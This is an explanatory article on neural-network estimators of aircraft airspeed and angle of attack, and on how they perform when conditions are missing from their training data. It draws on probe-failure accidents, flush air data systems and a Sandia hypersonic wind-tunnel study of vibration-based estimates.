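# How neural-network estimators of airspeed and angle of attack perform in conditions missing from their training data

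## What a learned airspeed or angle-of-attack sensor does

An aircraft stays up because of its motion through the air, regardless of its motion over the ground. Three numbers describe its motion through the air. Airspeed is its speed relative to the air. Angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and a reference line on the aircraft, usually the wing chord or the body axis. Sideslip is the corresponding sideways angle, between the oncoming air and the aircraft's plane of symmetry. Most aircraft measure these with probes and vanes that stick out into the airflow. A learned estimator is a model, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to recorded data to estimate airspeed or angle of attack from other sensor signals. It is one kind of synthetic sensor, software that computes a quantity from other instruments instead of measuring it directly. Other synthetic sensors do the same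 job with equations.

Airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip matter because the aerodynamic forces on the aircraft depend on them. Aerodynamic force is $F = qSC$, where $S$ is the wing area, $q$ is the dynamic pressure (at low speed, half the air density times the square of the airspeed) and $C$ is a coefficient that depends on angle of attack and sideslip. *Techniques for effective virtual sensor development and implementation* (Brandl, 2020) stresses that this dependence is nonlinear. Lift grows with angle of attack until the wing stalls, when the air separates from the wing and lift falls.

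### Probes, vanes and how they fail

A pitot probe is an open tube that faces forward. Air entering it comes to rest, which raises its pressure to the total pressure $P_t$. A separate port on the fuselage supplies the static pressure $P_s$ of the surrounding air. At low speed, the airspeed is $V = \sqrt{2(P_t - P_s)/\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the air density.

An Airbus A330 has three pitot probes, and three computers each calculate a speed independently. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, the flight control computers use the median of the three speeds. If one speed strays too far from the other two, they drop it and average the remaining pair. If those two then differ too much, the computers drop both and switch to a control mode with fewer protections.

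Voting of this kind copes well with one bad probe, but ice crystals can reach all three. The crystals bounce off the outside of a probe but collect inside the tube when they arrive faster than the heater can melt them. The measured total pressure then falls towards the static pressure, and the computed speed drops although the aircraft has not slowed. If two probes iced up equally, the vote would reject the correct one. The BEA concluded that crystals had probably blocked the probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The blockage would normally have cleared in a minute or two, but the autopilot disconnected, the copilots made control inputs that destabilised the flight path, and the crew never diagnosed the stall that followed. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings became wrong, killing all 228 people aboard. DW's *French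 court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that both companies were convicted of corporate manslaughter and said they would appeal.

Angle of attack is usually measured by a small vane on the side of the nose, which turns to line up with the local flow. Faulty vane readings started the sequence of events that led to both Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had a vane on each side, but its MCAS software, which pushes the nose down at high angles of attack, acted on only one of them. Indonesian investigators said this left MCAS vulnerable to a single erroneous input, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor was a repaired replacement with a 21° bias that the airline had not detected (Bellamy, 2019). On Ethiopian Airlines flight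 302, the following March, the left sensor reached 74.5° while the right one read 15.3°, according to preliminary findings summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation (2019). The US NTSB attributes the left sensor's reading to the vane breaking off after it struck something, most likely a bird.

Boeing could have compared the two vanes' readings, and a third vane would have allowed a majority vote to identify the faulty one. But identical sensors can share a fault. Brandl cites an investigation by Airbus and Thales which found that machining oil left behind during manufacture could slow the movement of vanes, possibly several on one aircraft. Brandl also cites an Airbus A321 on which two angle-of-attack probes jammed during a climb and set off a protection system. A second source that relies on different physics is less likely to fail at the same time for the same reason. Extra probes are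 also impractical on most small drones, because a heated probe can draw 150 to 400 watts and there is neither the power nor the room for three. On some military aircraft, the probe itself can reduce stability. *In-Flight Demonstration of a Real-Time Flush Airdata Sensing (RT-FADS) System* (Whitmore, Davis and Fife, 1995) reports that the X-31 fighter's nose boom disturbed the airflow enough to cause sideways instability at high angles of attack.

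### Three kinds of input

The oldest family of learned estimators reads surface pressure. A flush air data system has ports level with the aircraft's skin and converts their readings into airspeed and flow angles. An idealised nose shows why this can work. On a sphere in frictionless flow, the pressure at a point is $P_\infty + q(1 - \tfrac{9}{4}\sin^2\sigma)$, where $P_\infty$ is the static pressure and $\sigma$ is the angle between that point and the spot where the air meets the nose head-on. Put one port 45° below the tip and another 45° above it, and with no sideslip the lower reading exceeds the upper by

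$$\Delta P = \tfrac{9}{4}\, q \sin 2\alpha ,$$

with $\alpha$ the angle of attack. A port at the tip, read against static pressure, supplies a second equation, and the two together fix $q$ and $\alpha$.

At 10 m/s near sea level, one degree of angle of attack changes $\Delta P$ by only about 5 pascals. *Flush Air Data Sensing for Soaring-Capable UAVs*, the source of this derivation, gives a figure twice as large because it omits the factor of one half from the dynamic pressure. In work presented in 2013, Quindlen and Langelaan fitted such a system to a two-metre model glider, using pressure sensors with a range of ±2,000 pascals. Their measurements also departed from the formula in a way that depended on speed, which they attributed to viscosity, the pointed shape of the nose and the wing's effect on the static port, among other things. A network fitted to measured pressures can account for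 such departures without anyone modelling them. Calibrated equations can also account for them, up to a point. The 1995 NASA system of Whitmore and colleagues solved a corrected version of the pressure formula for 11 ports on an F-18, and its angle of attack agreed with that from the aircraft's own air data computer to about 0.2°.

A second family of estimators uses inertial and control signals, in effect solving $F = qSC$ for the coefficient $C$. Accelerometers give the force, and dividing it by $qS$ gives the coefficient, from which the software infers the angle of attack after allowing for the positions of the control surfaces. In one early neural design that Brandl reviews, a network took accelerations, airspeed, dynamic pressure, pitch angle and tail settings, and kept its error below 1.1° in 28 simulated flights. Its designers needed separate networks for take-off, landing and cruise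 configurations. Many estimators of this kind still take dynamic pressure from a pitot probe, so a blocked probe can corrupt both the estimate and the measurement it is meant to back up. Inertial instruments also do not measure the wind. Brandl shows that infinitely many air-velocity vectors can fit the same set of readings, so the estimator has to choose among them using what it learned from its training flights.

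The third family measures how the structure responds to the air. Air loads bend and twist a wing, and pressure fluctuations make its skin vibrate, so strain gauges or accelerometers inside can detect the state of the flow with no opening to the outside. Araujo-Estrada and Windsor, in *Artificial Neural Network-Based Flight Control Using Distributed Sensors*, put 16 strain gauges and 30 pressure sensors on half the wing of a model aircraft and trained networks to hold a commanded angle of attack in a wind tunnel. A network given strain signals but no pressure signals was able to hold the angle. This is only indirect evidence about estimation, because the network produced an elevator command rather than an estimate of the angle. It also received the wind speed, the pitch rate and the commanded angle, which could account for much of its success.

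### Fitting a network, step by step

Quindlen and Langelaan describe each stage of the glider experiment, so it works well as an example. They first recorded signals together with labels, the reference values that the network should reproduce. They put the glider on a motorised mount in a wind tunnel and raised the airspeed from 9 to 27 m/s in steps of about 1 m/s. At each speed, they moved the glider through angles of attack and sideslip one degree at a time. The mount supplied the true angles, and the tunnel's own pressure sensors supplied the true airspeed.

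The next step is to divide the recording into examples. At each position, the experimenters averaged 101 readings taken over roughly two seconds, which left 4,648 examples of three pressure differences each. Averaging suits a stationary model. When the signal varies, as with vibration or a manoeuvre, engineers usually divide the recording into windows, which are short runs of consecutive samples, and give the network all the samples in each window to preserve their order.

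Then comes the fit. Each network computed a weighted sum of its three inputs in each of, say, 30 units, passed each sum through an S-shaped function and added up the results with further weights. That makes 151 adjustable numbers. Training starts from arbitrary values and changes them step by step to reduce the mean squared error

$$E(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x_i; w) - y_i\bigr)^2 ,$$

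where $x_i$ is the $i$-th set of signals, $y_i$ its label and $f(x_i; w)$ the network's output with weights $w$. Squaring makes a few large errors cost more than many small ones. It also means that a condition with a thousand examples pulls on the weights a hundred times as often as a condition with ten.

Last, the experimenters tested the trained networks on held-out data. They had split the examples at random, with 70% for fitting, 15% for deciding when to stop training and 15% for the test. With 30 units per network, the typical (root-mean-square) test errors were 0.18 m/s in airspeed, 0.54° in angle of attack and 0.17° in sideslip. With 45 units, the angle-of-attack error fell to 0.41°, while the airspeed error rose slightly.

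### Dots on a plane

The usefulness of such a figure depends on where the test examples lie relative to the training examples. Each training example can be plotted as a dot on a graph of angle of attack against airspeed. Ignoring sideslip, the glider data form a regular grid. Coverage is the density of the dots over the region where the estimator will have to work. Interpolation is estimating at a state between dots, and extrapolation is estimating beyond their outer edge. Squared error doesn't directly constrain the network's output where there are no dots. A smooth function can err only a little between closely spaced dots, but far outside them its output can be almost anything.

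A random split tests little besides interpolation. When 70% of the points in a grid are used for training, there is a 91% chance that a withheld interior point has at least one training point next to it in angle of attack, one degree away. The glider's 0.54° error is therefore for points about a degree from the training data. A stricter test withholds entire recordings or a continuous block of data. In a centre-block holdout, for example, the network trains on the beginning and end of every recording and is tested on the middle.

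Flight data rarely cover a regular grid of speeds and angles. In steady level flight lift equals weight, so an aircraft flies at a high angle of attack when slow and a low angle when fast. Ordinary flying at one weight and altitude therefore puts nearly all the data points along one curved band. A hard pull-up at high speed falls well outside that band. Its speed and angle may each occur somewhere in the training data but never together, so checking each range separately would not flag it. Brandl found a similar gap in flight data from an ultralight aircraft. Plotted as angle of attack against sideslip, the data formed a cross and left the corners of the required region empty. Wind-tunnel data can also have gaps. Quindlen and Langelaan had to cut the range of angles short at the highest speeds because the glider's wing pulled harder than the mount's motor could resist.

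Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the estimator and the data it receives in use, so it can occur even at a flight condition that the training data includes. When the glider flew, all three of its pressure sensors were off from their wind-tunnel values by a constant amount, for reasons its builders never found. They noticed because the readings were off even with the aircraft at rest, and they subtracted the offset by hand. A network would not have corrected the offset itself and would have turned the shifted pressures into a plausible but wrong speed.

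The plot also doesn't show how conditions change over time. A run is one continuous recording, in a tunnel or in flight. The aircraft stays at one point on the plot while conditions are constant and moves across it during a transient, but the individual points look the same in both cases. The glider team recorded sweeps and sudden steps in the tunnel but left them out of the training data. In flight, their network detected the nose pitching down and up when the pilot moved the elevator. Its accuracy during these movements is unknown because the glider had no independent angle-of-attack sensor, and the only comparison value, calculated from GPS speed, is valid only in steady flight.

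### From fighter noses to small drones

Rohloff, Whitmore and Catton published one of the first neural flush systems in 1998, using pressures from 11 ports on a NASA F/A-18B. Brandl gives its stated uncertainty as 1% in static pressure and 2% in dynamic pressure, the latter equivalent to about 1% in airspeed at low speed. In *A neural network approach to the calibration of a flush air data system*, Crowther and Lamont (2001) tested the forebody of a stealthy aircraft in a wind tunnel at angles of attack up to 25°. With five ports, the errors were 0.32 m/s in airspeed and 0.81° in angle of attack. With 22 ports, they were 0.095 m/s and 0.15°. The tunnel data came from just three speeds, 32, 37 and 45 m/s, so good accuracy at those speeds is weak evidence of accuracy at 41 m/s. The networks also performed badly when one sensor failed. This is a kind of distribution shift, because a dead port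 produces a pressure pattern that is absent from training data collected with working sensors. Crowther and Lamont reduced the problem by adding spare sensors, or by first passing the readings through another network trained to reproduce normal patterns.

Neural networks appealed in these years partly because they were compact. *Fault-Tolerant Procedures for Air Data Elaboration* (2006) describes the difficulty of storing large look-up tables in flight computers and uses small networks for Mach number and static pressure. Compactness also suited drones. In *Neural-network-based flush air data sensing system demonstrated on a mini air vehicle* (2010), Samy, Postlethwaite and colleagues moved the ports from the nose to the leading edge of the wing because the vehicle had a propeller at the nose. They cut the weight of the instruments by 80% and the cost by 97%. The work on the model glider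 followed in 2013.

By 2020 the literature was large, but its results were hard to compare. Brandl reviewed 62 articles on estimating air data and wind and found that most proposals had reached level 5 or lower on the nine-level technology readiness scale, well short of an operational product. The articles also had no common measure of uncertainty. Many reported one average error for a whole test, which hides whether the error is spread evenly or concentrated in a few manoeuvres. Estimates from Brandl's own network, for the ultralight, were less certain on real flight data than on simulated data, and Brandl spends much of the thesis trying to even out the network's errors by choosing training manoeuvres more carefully and adding simulated ones. More recent work has moved to harsher settings, including a hypersonic wind tunnel at Sandia National Laboratories, where researchers could directly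 compare constant and changing conditions.

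## A hypersonic wind-tunnel test of constant and changing conditions

Quindlen and Langelaan's glider flights did not show how accurate a network is during a manoeuvre. A wind tunnel can help to answer that question if its instruments keep recording speed and angle while the conditions change. Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) describe such an experiment at Sandia in *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements*. They attached vibration sensors to the inside of a steel cone, placed it in a flow at five or eight times the speed of sound, and trained neural networks to estimate airspeed and angle of attack from the vibration. Conditions stayed constant in some runs, while the speed or the angle changed in others. The networks made larger errors in the changing runs, where the errors generally grew when the researchers withheld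 more of the middle of each run from training.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aeroshell Skin-based Navigation for Inertial Navigation Enhancement* (2026), which describes a pending patent, the sensors are intended to help a vehicle navigate after it loses GPS. An inertial navigation system adds up measured accelerations to get velocity, then adds up velocities to get position. Every measurement contains some noise, so the position error keeps growing. A separate measurement of airspeed slows that growth.

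### The cone, the tunnel and the 16 runs

The cone is hollow stainless steel, 0.517 m long, with a wall 12.7 mm thick, a sharp tip and sides that slope 7° away from its axis. Eight lines of 48 piezoelectric tiles each run along the inside from front to back. Piezoelectric material generates a voltage when it deforms, so the voltages change as the wall bends and stretches. The researchers used one line and left the other seven for later work.

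The wall vibrates because of turbulence in the boundary layer, the thin layer of gas that the surface slows down. This turbulence makes the pressure on the surface fluctuate rapidly and randomly. In *Direct Numerical Simulation of Turbulent Pressure Fluctuations over a Cone*, Liu, Duan and colleagues simulated the flow over a cone of the same shape and length at this tunnel's Mach 8 conditions. The layer was 3 mm thick about three quarters of the way along the cone.

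Stronger vibration doesn't always mean faster flow, though. In *Fluid-Structure Interactions using Controlled Disturbances on a Slender Cone at Mach 8*, Casper, Beresh and colleagues fitted a thin panel into a similar cone and varied the Reynolds number, which is density times speed times length divided by viscosity. A higher Reynolds number makes a boundary layer more likely to be turbulent. The panel vibrated most during transition, when the flow over it kept switching between smooth and turbulent, and less once the layer was fully turbulent. The panel was 1 mm thick and far more flexible than the wall in the later experiment, so the wall may not vibrate in exactly the same way. Still, the result is a reason to give a network the whole pattern of vibration, along the cone and over time, instead of its strength alone.

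In the tunnel, gas from a high-pressure supply rushes through a nozzle into a vacuum. Pandey, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Hypersonic Shock-Wave/Boundary-Layer Interaction on a Three-Dimensional Expansion-Compression Geometry*, list the operating ranges: air heated to between 330 and 890 kelvin at Mach 5, and nitrogen at between 500 and 890 kelvin at Mach 8. The Mach number is the flow speed divided by the speed of sound. The operators choose it by installing a particular nozzle, so it stays essentially fixed during a run. For an ideal gas, the speed $V$ is then

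$$V = M\sqrt{\frac{\gamma R T_0}{1 + \tfrac{\gamma - 1}{2}M^2}} ,$$

where $M$ is the Mach number, $T_0$ is the temperature of the gas before it expands, $R$ is the gas constant for that gas and $\gamma$ is 1.4. Liu and colleagues give 1,087 m/s for the flow in the Mach 8 nozzle when the supply is at 617 kelvin. That is slow for Mach 8 because the gas cools to about 46 kelvin as it expands, and sound travels slowly in cold gas.

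By this formula, the speed in a fixed nozzle can change appreciably only if the gas temperature changes, and it varies with the square root of that temperature. When the speed changes during a run, the temperature therefore changes too, and in this experiment so does the Reynolds number.

Smith and colleagues recorded 16 runs of 16 seconds each. They describe the Reynolds number in each as low, mid or high.

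| Runs | Mach | Reynolds number | Angle of attack | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-1, Z-3 | 8 | low | held at 0° | constant |
| Z-2 | 8 | high | held at 0° | constant |
| Z-4 | 8 | high to mid | held at 0° | speed changing |
| Z-5 | 8 | mid to low | held at 0° | speed changing |
| Z-6 | 5 | low | held at 0° | constant |
| Z-7 | 5 | mid to low | held at 0° | speed changing |
| NZ-1, NZ-2 | 8 | mid | swept | angle changing |
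| NZ-3 | 8 | high | swept | angle changing |
| NZ-4 | 8 | low | held at 9° | constant |
| NZ-5 | 8 | high | held at 9° | constant |
| NZ-6, NZ-7, NZ-8 | 5 | low, mid, high | swept | angle changing |
| NZ-9 | 5 | high | held at 9° | constant |

The sweeps took the cone through 0°, ±3°, ±6° and ±8.5°. Seven runs had constant conditions, three had changing speed and six had changing angle.

### From vibration to speed and angle

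The recording equipment sampled each tile 250,000 times a second and the tunnel's speed and angle 100 times a second. After filtering out electromagnetic interference, the researchers cut the signals into 16-millisecond windows, each containing 4,000 readings from each of 48 tiles, or 192,000 numbers. They labeled each window with the average of the reference speeds and angles recorded during it. Each average uses only one or two reference measurements, which can add some error when conditions change quickly.

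The network is convolutional, meaning it slides small grids of weights across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The input is a rectangle with the 48 tiles along one side and 4,000 moments along the other. A wave travelling down the cone reaches each tile slightly later than the one before, so it appears on the rectangle as a slanted line. The same grid of weights can respond to that slant wherever and whenever it occurs. Reusing the weights keeps the network small. It has three convolutional stages, with 32, 64 and 128 channels, and about 200,000 adjustable numbers, roughly as many as there are readings in a single window.

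There were really two estimation problems, with separate training data. For the seven runs at zero angle, the network produced one number, the speed. For the other nine, it produced two components of velocity: $v_x$ along the cone's axis and $v_y$ at right angles to it. Simple trigonometry then gives the angle of attack $\alpha$ and the speed $V$:

$$\alpha = \tan^{-1}\!\left(\frac{v_y}{v_x}\right), \qquad V = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} .$$

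At 1,087 m/s and 6°, for example, $v_x$ is about 1,081 m/s and $v_y$ about 114 m/s. Raising the angle to 7° increases $v_y$ by 19 m/s but lowers $v_x$ by only about 2 m/s. The estimated angle therefore depends almost entirely on $v_y$, and the estimated speed almost entirely on $v_x$. If the network overestimates $v_y$ by 8 m/s and gets $v_x$ right, the angle is wrong by about 0.4° while the speed is wrong by less than 1 m/s. Because an estimate can be accurate in speed but noticeably wrong in angle, the two errors need to be reported separately.

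### Withholding the middle of each run

The researchers overlapped the training windows to get more examples from each recording. A new window started every 3.2 milliseconds, so each shared 80% of its readings with the next. This overlap would have invalidated a test based on a random split. If someone had shuffled all the windows and assigned 80% to training, any given test window would have had a 96% chance of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. A network could then have achieved a low test error just by matching test windows to near-copies in its training data, a problem called leakage.

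Smith and colleagues avoided it with a centre-block holdout. They divided each run into blocks before cutting it into windows. They tested on the middle 10%, or 1.6 seconds, and trained on 80%. The remaining 10%, taken from near the beginning and end, was validation data for deciding when to stop training. No window crossed a boundary between blocks, so no reading appeared in both training and test data. The test windows did not overlap each other, which left 100 per run.

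Separating the blocks also reduces leakage between windows that share no readings but are nearly alike because they come from almost the same moment. In a 1.6-second block, the average test window is 0.4 seconds, or 25 window lengths, from the nearest data outside the block.

The test is easier on a constant run, because the middle has the same speed and angle as the beginning and end, so the network has already trained on thousands of windows at the test condition. If the speed falls throughout a run, the middle contains speeds that occur at neither end. Withholding the centre block then tests how well the network interpolates across a gap, and the experimenters can widen the gap by withholding more of the run.

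### Errors in constant and changing runs

In the four constant runs at zero angle, the mean error in speed was below 2.5 m/s, and the 90th percentile (the value that 90% of errors fall below) was under 3.5 m/s. In the three runs with changing speed, the mean errors were between 2 and 6 m/s and the 90th percentiles between 4 and 9 m/s.

Noise in the reference values is too small to explain the worst of these errors. The researchers smoothed the tunnel's speed readings before using them as labels. At Mach 8, 90% of the raw readings lay within 1.3 m/s of the smoothed curve.

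During the changing runs, the estimates fluctuated on both sides of the reference speed. Smith and colleagues saw no large tendency to read consistently high or low, and conclude that the main problem was scatter. Errors on the training data were about as large as errors on the test data, which they reasonably take as evidence that the network had not simply memorised its training windows. This also means that the changing runs produced larger errors than the constant runs even in the stretches used for training. The withheld middle 10% of the run cannot be the main reason for those errors. They could arise because each speed in a changing run has fewer training windows than the single speed in a constant run, or because a changing signal is itself harder to interpret.

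The angle estimates followed the same pattern. Errors were substantially lower in the three runs at a constant 9° than in the six sweeps, and among the sweeps the estimates generally stayed closer to the true angle at Mach 8 than at Mach 5. The constant runs and the sweeps are not fully comparable, because all three constant runs used the same angle and no sweep reached it. A network could therefore do well on the constant runs by recognising them and estimating 9°, without having learned how vibration varies with angle.

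### What the median filter removes

Because the estimates scattered around the reference, the researchers added a moving-median filter, which outputs the median of six consecutive estimates. For example, if the six speeds are 1,085, 1,088, 1,086, 1,180, 1,087 and 1,084 m/s, the one bad value pulls their average up to 1,102 m/s, but their median is 1,086.5 m/s. The filter reduces the output from 62 estimates a second to about 10 and adds some delay.

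Smith and colleagues pooled the test blocks of all the runs in each group and reported the errors with and without the filter:

| Error on test data | Speed, zero-angle runs (m/s) | Angle of attack (°) | Speed, nonzero-angle runs (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, unfiltered | 2.68 | 0.50 | 2.82 |
| Mean, filtered | 2.27 | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| 90th percentile, unfiltered | 7.15 | 1.13 | 4.98 |
| 90th percentile, filtered | 5.97 | 1.04 | 3.70 |
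| Maximum, unfiltered | 13.6 | 4.00 | 93.9 |
| Maximum, filtered | 8.51 | 1.59 | 7.25 |

As percentages of the reference values, the filtered mean errors are 0.21%, 8.25% and 0.19%. The percentage for angle is much larger partly because the angles are small. For example, an error of half a degree is 10% of a 5° angle.

The filter affects the maximum errors most. In the nonzero-angle runs, it reduced the largest speed error from 93.9 m/s, nearly 8% of the true value, to 7.25 m/s. For a control system, removing errors of that size could matter more than a small improvement in the average error.

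The average error fell much less, by 15% for speed at zero angle, 12% for angle of attack and 33% for speed at nonzero angles. If the errors in six successive windows were independent and roughly bell-shaped, taking the median would have cut the average error by a little more than half. Much of the error must therefore have lasted longer than the 96 milliseconds that the filter spans. A median cannot remove an error that all six estimates share, and Smith and colleagues note that the filter did little to reduce the remaining bias.

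Averaging for longer helps when the signal is random. In a related experiment, Swift and El-Kady (2026), in *Piezoelectric tiles for passive flow rate monitoring across a surface*, attached tiles to a pipe and compared its vibration with the speed of the air inside. The correlation improved as they averaged over longer periods, and they settled on 10 seconds. That is acceptable for a ventilation duct, where the flow changes slowly, but it would take up most of a 16-second tunnel run.

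### Withholding up to half of each run

In the more informative test, Smith and colleagues varied the size of the gap, withholding the middle 10% of every run, then 20%, and so on up to 50%. Networks trained on identical data differ slightly because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The researchers therefore trained five networks for each gap size, 25 in all for the zero-angle runs, and reported the average error and the spread among the five.

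Suppose the speed falls at a steady rate during a run. Withholding the middle 10% of the run removes a tenth of the speed range, and every withheld speed is within a twentieth of the range of a remaining speed. Withholding the middle 50% removes half the range, and the speeds in the centre are a quarter of the range from the nearest remaining speed. If the speed is constant, withholding data leaves no gap in the speeds covered, however much of the run is missing.

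In the four runs with constant conditions, the error did not rise systematically as the share of data withheld grew from 10% to 50%, and the five networks differed only modestly. In the three runs with changing conditions, the error generally rose, mildly in Z-4 and Z-7 and substantially in Z-5.

The constant runs serve as a control. They lost the same proportion of data as the changing runs, but their errors did not rise, so having fewer examples does little harm as long as the remaining ones still represent the test condition. Errors rose in the changing runs because they lost the particular speeds used in the test. This is good evidence that coverage matters, and it is stronger than the comparison between constant and changing runs because each run can be compared with itself.

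The evidence from run Z-5 is harder to interpret. Its speed changed faster than in the other runs, so it had fewer windows near any given speed, and Smith and colleagues attribute its large errors to that shortage. But the fast change could also have made each window harder for the networks to estimate from, and a single run can't separate the two effects. The spread between the five networks doesn't help, because it measures how much the result depends on the randomness of training, not how much a repeat of Z-5 would differ from the original.

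The researchers repeated the procedure with the nine nonzero-angle runs. The error in angle again stayed flat in the runs at a constant 9° and rose in the sweeps as the training data included fewer of the intermediate angles.

In all six sweeps, the cone's descent from 6° to 3° fell within the middle portion withheld from training, so no network had trained on that movement. The estimates still followed the descent. Smith and colleagues describe the agreement as good in the three Mach 8 sweeps and decent in the three Mach 5 sweeps, although the estimates were noisier than in the constant runs and sometimes consistently too high or too low.

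This is the study's best evidence that a network can handle a change missing from its training data, but the evidence is modest. The missing range is only 3° wide, and the training data include angles on both sides of it. The networks may also have trained on angles between 3° and 6° while the cone was moving the other way. If so, only the direction of movement was new to them. A stricter test would exclude every window between 3° and 6° from training, in every run and whichever way the cone was moving.

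### Overlap between runs and the missing combinations

That stricter test matters because each network trained on part of every run in its group, so a speed or angle withheld from one run may appear in the training data from another. Runs Z-1 and Z-3 had the same nominal conditions, as did NZ-1 and NZ-2. Run Z-5 ended at a low Reynolds number, where Z-1 and Z-3 had stayed for all 16 seconds. The gaps in coverage may be smaller than one would infer from the share of data withheld, in which case the experiment understates how much a real gap would harm the estimates.

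Smith and colleagues did not hold out any complete run or tunnel condition for testing. Every test block had training data from the same recording on both sides of it, with the same sensors, the same mounting and nearly the same cone temperature. In service, each flight would be a new recording, so the network would have no training data from it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They leave open whether the accuracy would hold across more conditions and whether the network relies partly on signatures peculiar to individual runs, and they propose training on some runs and testing on others as future work.

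The pipe experiment gives some idea of how much error can increase on a new recording. Swift and El-Kady made three 300-second recordings of air flow, each covering the same full cycle of fan settings. They fitted a curve to one recording at a time and tested it on the other two. The root-mean-square error averaged 0.087 m/s on the recording used for the fit and 0.154 m/s on the others, nearly 80% more. They used one sensor and a simple exponential curve, so the ratio may not apply to a network with 48 sensors on a steel cone. Still, the error increased without any new flow conditions, and a centre-block holdout could not have revealed the increase.

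Swift and El-Kady also warn that their method assumes a fluid with constant properties, and that changes in density or viscosity might produce spurious results. In the tunnel runs with changing speed, the gas temperature also changed, which altered these properties. It is therefore difficult to tell how much the network was responding to speed and how much to other properties of the gas that changed with it.

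In the data, the speed changed only while the cone was at zero angle, and the angle changed only while the speed was roughly constant. The researchers did not combine a rapidly changing speed with a nonzero angle because the loads could have exceeded what the tunnel is designed to withstand. As a result, neither network was trained on anything like a sharp pull-up, in which a vehicle's speed and angle change at the same time.

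In flight at an altitude of 30 km, Mach 8 is about 2,400 m/s, more than twice the tunnel speed, because the air there is much warmer than the expanded gas in the tunnel. The tunnel also adds noise. Pandey and colleagues put the pressure fluctuations in the incoming flow at 3–5% of the mean at Mach 8 and 1–2% at Mach 5. Some of the vibration that the networks used may come from this noise, which a vehicle in free flight would not encounter.

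The reference speed is also uncertain. The tunnel has no instrument that measures speed directly, so the operators calculate it from the calibrated Mach number and the gas temperature. The calculated speed has a systematic uncertainty of about 7% (76 m/s at 1,087 m/s), according to the facility's documentation. Smith and colleagues report a mean error of 0.21% after filtering, or about 2.3 m/s at the same speed. A network could therefore match the reference to within 2.3 m/s while both were wrong by up to 76 m/s.

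Smith and colleagues say that their figures measure agreement with the tunnel's estimate, not accuracy in true airspeed. A constant bias in that estimate would shift the labels in both constant and changing runs, so it would not explain the difference between them. Such a bias matters more for navigation, where an unnoticed speed error of 76 m/s would put a vehicle more than 4 km out of position after one minute.

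## The first explanation: too few training examples near the test state

A network fitted by squared error tends to be accurate where it has many training examples. When speed or angle changes during a run, the recording covers many conditions but contains only a few examples of each. Smith and colleagues favour this explanation for the wind-tunnel runs with changing speed, citing "fewer samples per velocity level when acceleration is higher". If they are right, changing conditions are not inherently harder to estimate, and enough slow sweeps and repeated runs would reduce the error to that of a run under constant conditions.

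### Counting the examples at each speed

Each run in the Sandia experiment gave 12.8 seconds of training data in 16-millisecond windows, so a run at constant speed supplied about 800 separate windows (12.8/0.016), all at the same speed.

Suppose instead that the speed falls by 10 m/s every second, a rate chosen to keep the numbers round. The flow then spends a tenth of a second in each 1 m/s band, long enough for about six non-overlapping windows. The run still supplies 800 windows, but they are spread over 128 bands. Overlapping the windows, as the researchers did, raises both counts fivefold, so their ratio stays the same.

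Mean errors were 2–6 m/s in the changing runs and less than 2.5 m/s in the constant ones. The difference would have been much larger if the network had to estimate each band on its own from noisy examples. Its error would then shrink with the square root of the number of examples, making the error in the changing run about 11 times as large. One reason for the smaller difference is that the network uses the same weights at every speed, so windows recorded at 1,080 and 1,084 m/s also help determine the output at 1,082 m/s. The effective number of examples is therefore more than six, by an amount that depends on how smoothly the vibration varies with speed.

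Training also gives some conditions more weight than others. The seven runs at zero angle supplied 5,600 separate training windows, and 3,200 of those came from the four constant runs, which covered three nominal conditions. Two of the constant runs shared a condition, giving it 1,600 windows. Because every window counts equally in the squared error, reducing the mean squared error at that condition lowers the total as much as a reduction 267 times larger at a speed with six windows.

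### Wide gaps and sharp bends

The simplest way to estimate between two data points is to join them with a straight line. If the points are a distance $h$ apart and $f$ is the true curve, the error anywhere between them is at most

$$\frac{h^2}{8}\,\max|f''| ,$$

where $f''$, the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends. The parabola $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$ shows where the formula comes from. At $x = \pm h/2$ its height is $ch^2/8$, so the line joining those two points runs at that height. Halfway between them the curve is at zero, and the line misses it by exactly $ch^2/8$.

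The bound grows with the square of the gap, so making the gap five times wider raises the bound 25-fold. If the speed changes at a steady rate, withholding the middle 50% of a run instead of the middle 10% makes the gap five times wider. The errors in the tunnel grew far less than 25-fold, which is expected if interpolation contributed little to them to begin with. For example, an interpolation error of 0.05 m/s would grow to 1.25 m/s, on top of several metres per second of scatter unrelated to the gap.

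The bound illustrates the point but does not strictly apply to neural networks, because they do not generally interpolate linearly between training examples. A network's output can curve either way inside a gap, so its error can exceed the bound or fall well below it.

*On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) gives a looser result that applies to trained models more generally. It uses the fill distance, the greatest distance from any point in a dataset to its nearest training example. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the error and the true values can change as the inputs change. Every test point lies within one fill distance of some training example, so its expected error can exceed the error at that example only by an amount proportional to the fill distance, plus an allowance for uncertain labels. The complete bound also includes the largest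 expected error on the training set, which closer spacing does not reduce. For an air data estimator, these distances are between sets of sensor readings, and engineers seldom know the limiting rates. The theorem therefore supports the general idea but does not give a number usable in design.

How sharply the pressure curve bends matters as much as the gaps in the training data. For the two ports on an idealised nose, the pressure difference was $\tfrac{9}{4}q\sin 2\alpha$. At 10 m/s, a straight line across the gap from 5° to 10° misses that curve by at most 0.18 pascals, which corresponds to 0.04° of angle, so leaving out those angles would make little difference.

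Gaps in the data can cause larger errors near stall, where the lift curve flattens. Brandl measured a lift coefficient that rose by 0.085 per degree on the ultralight aircraft. Suppose the curve levels off from this slope over two degrees. With data at every degree, the interpolation error is at most 0.005, equivalent to 0.06° on the straight part of the curve. With data every five degrees, it is at most 0.13, or about 1.6°.

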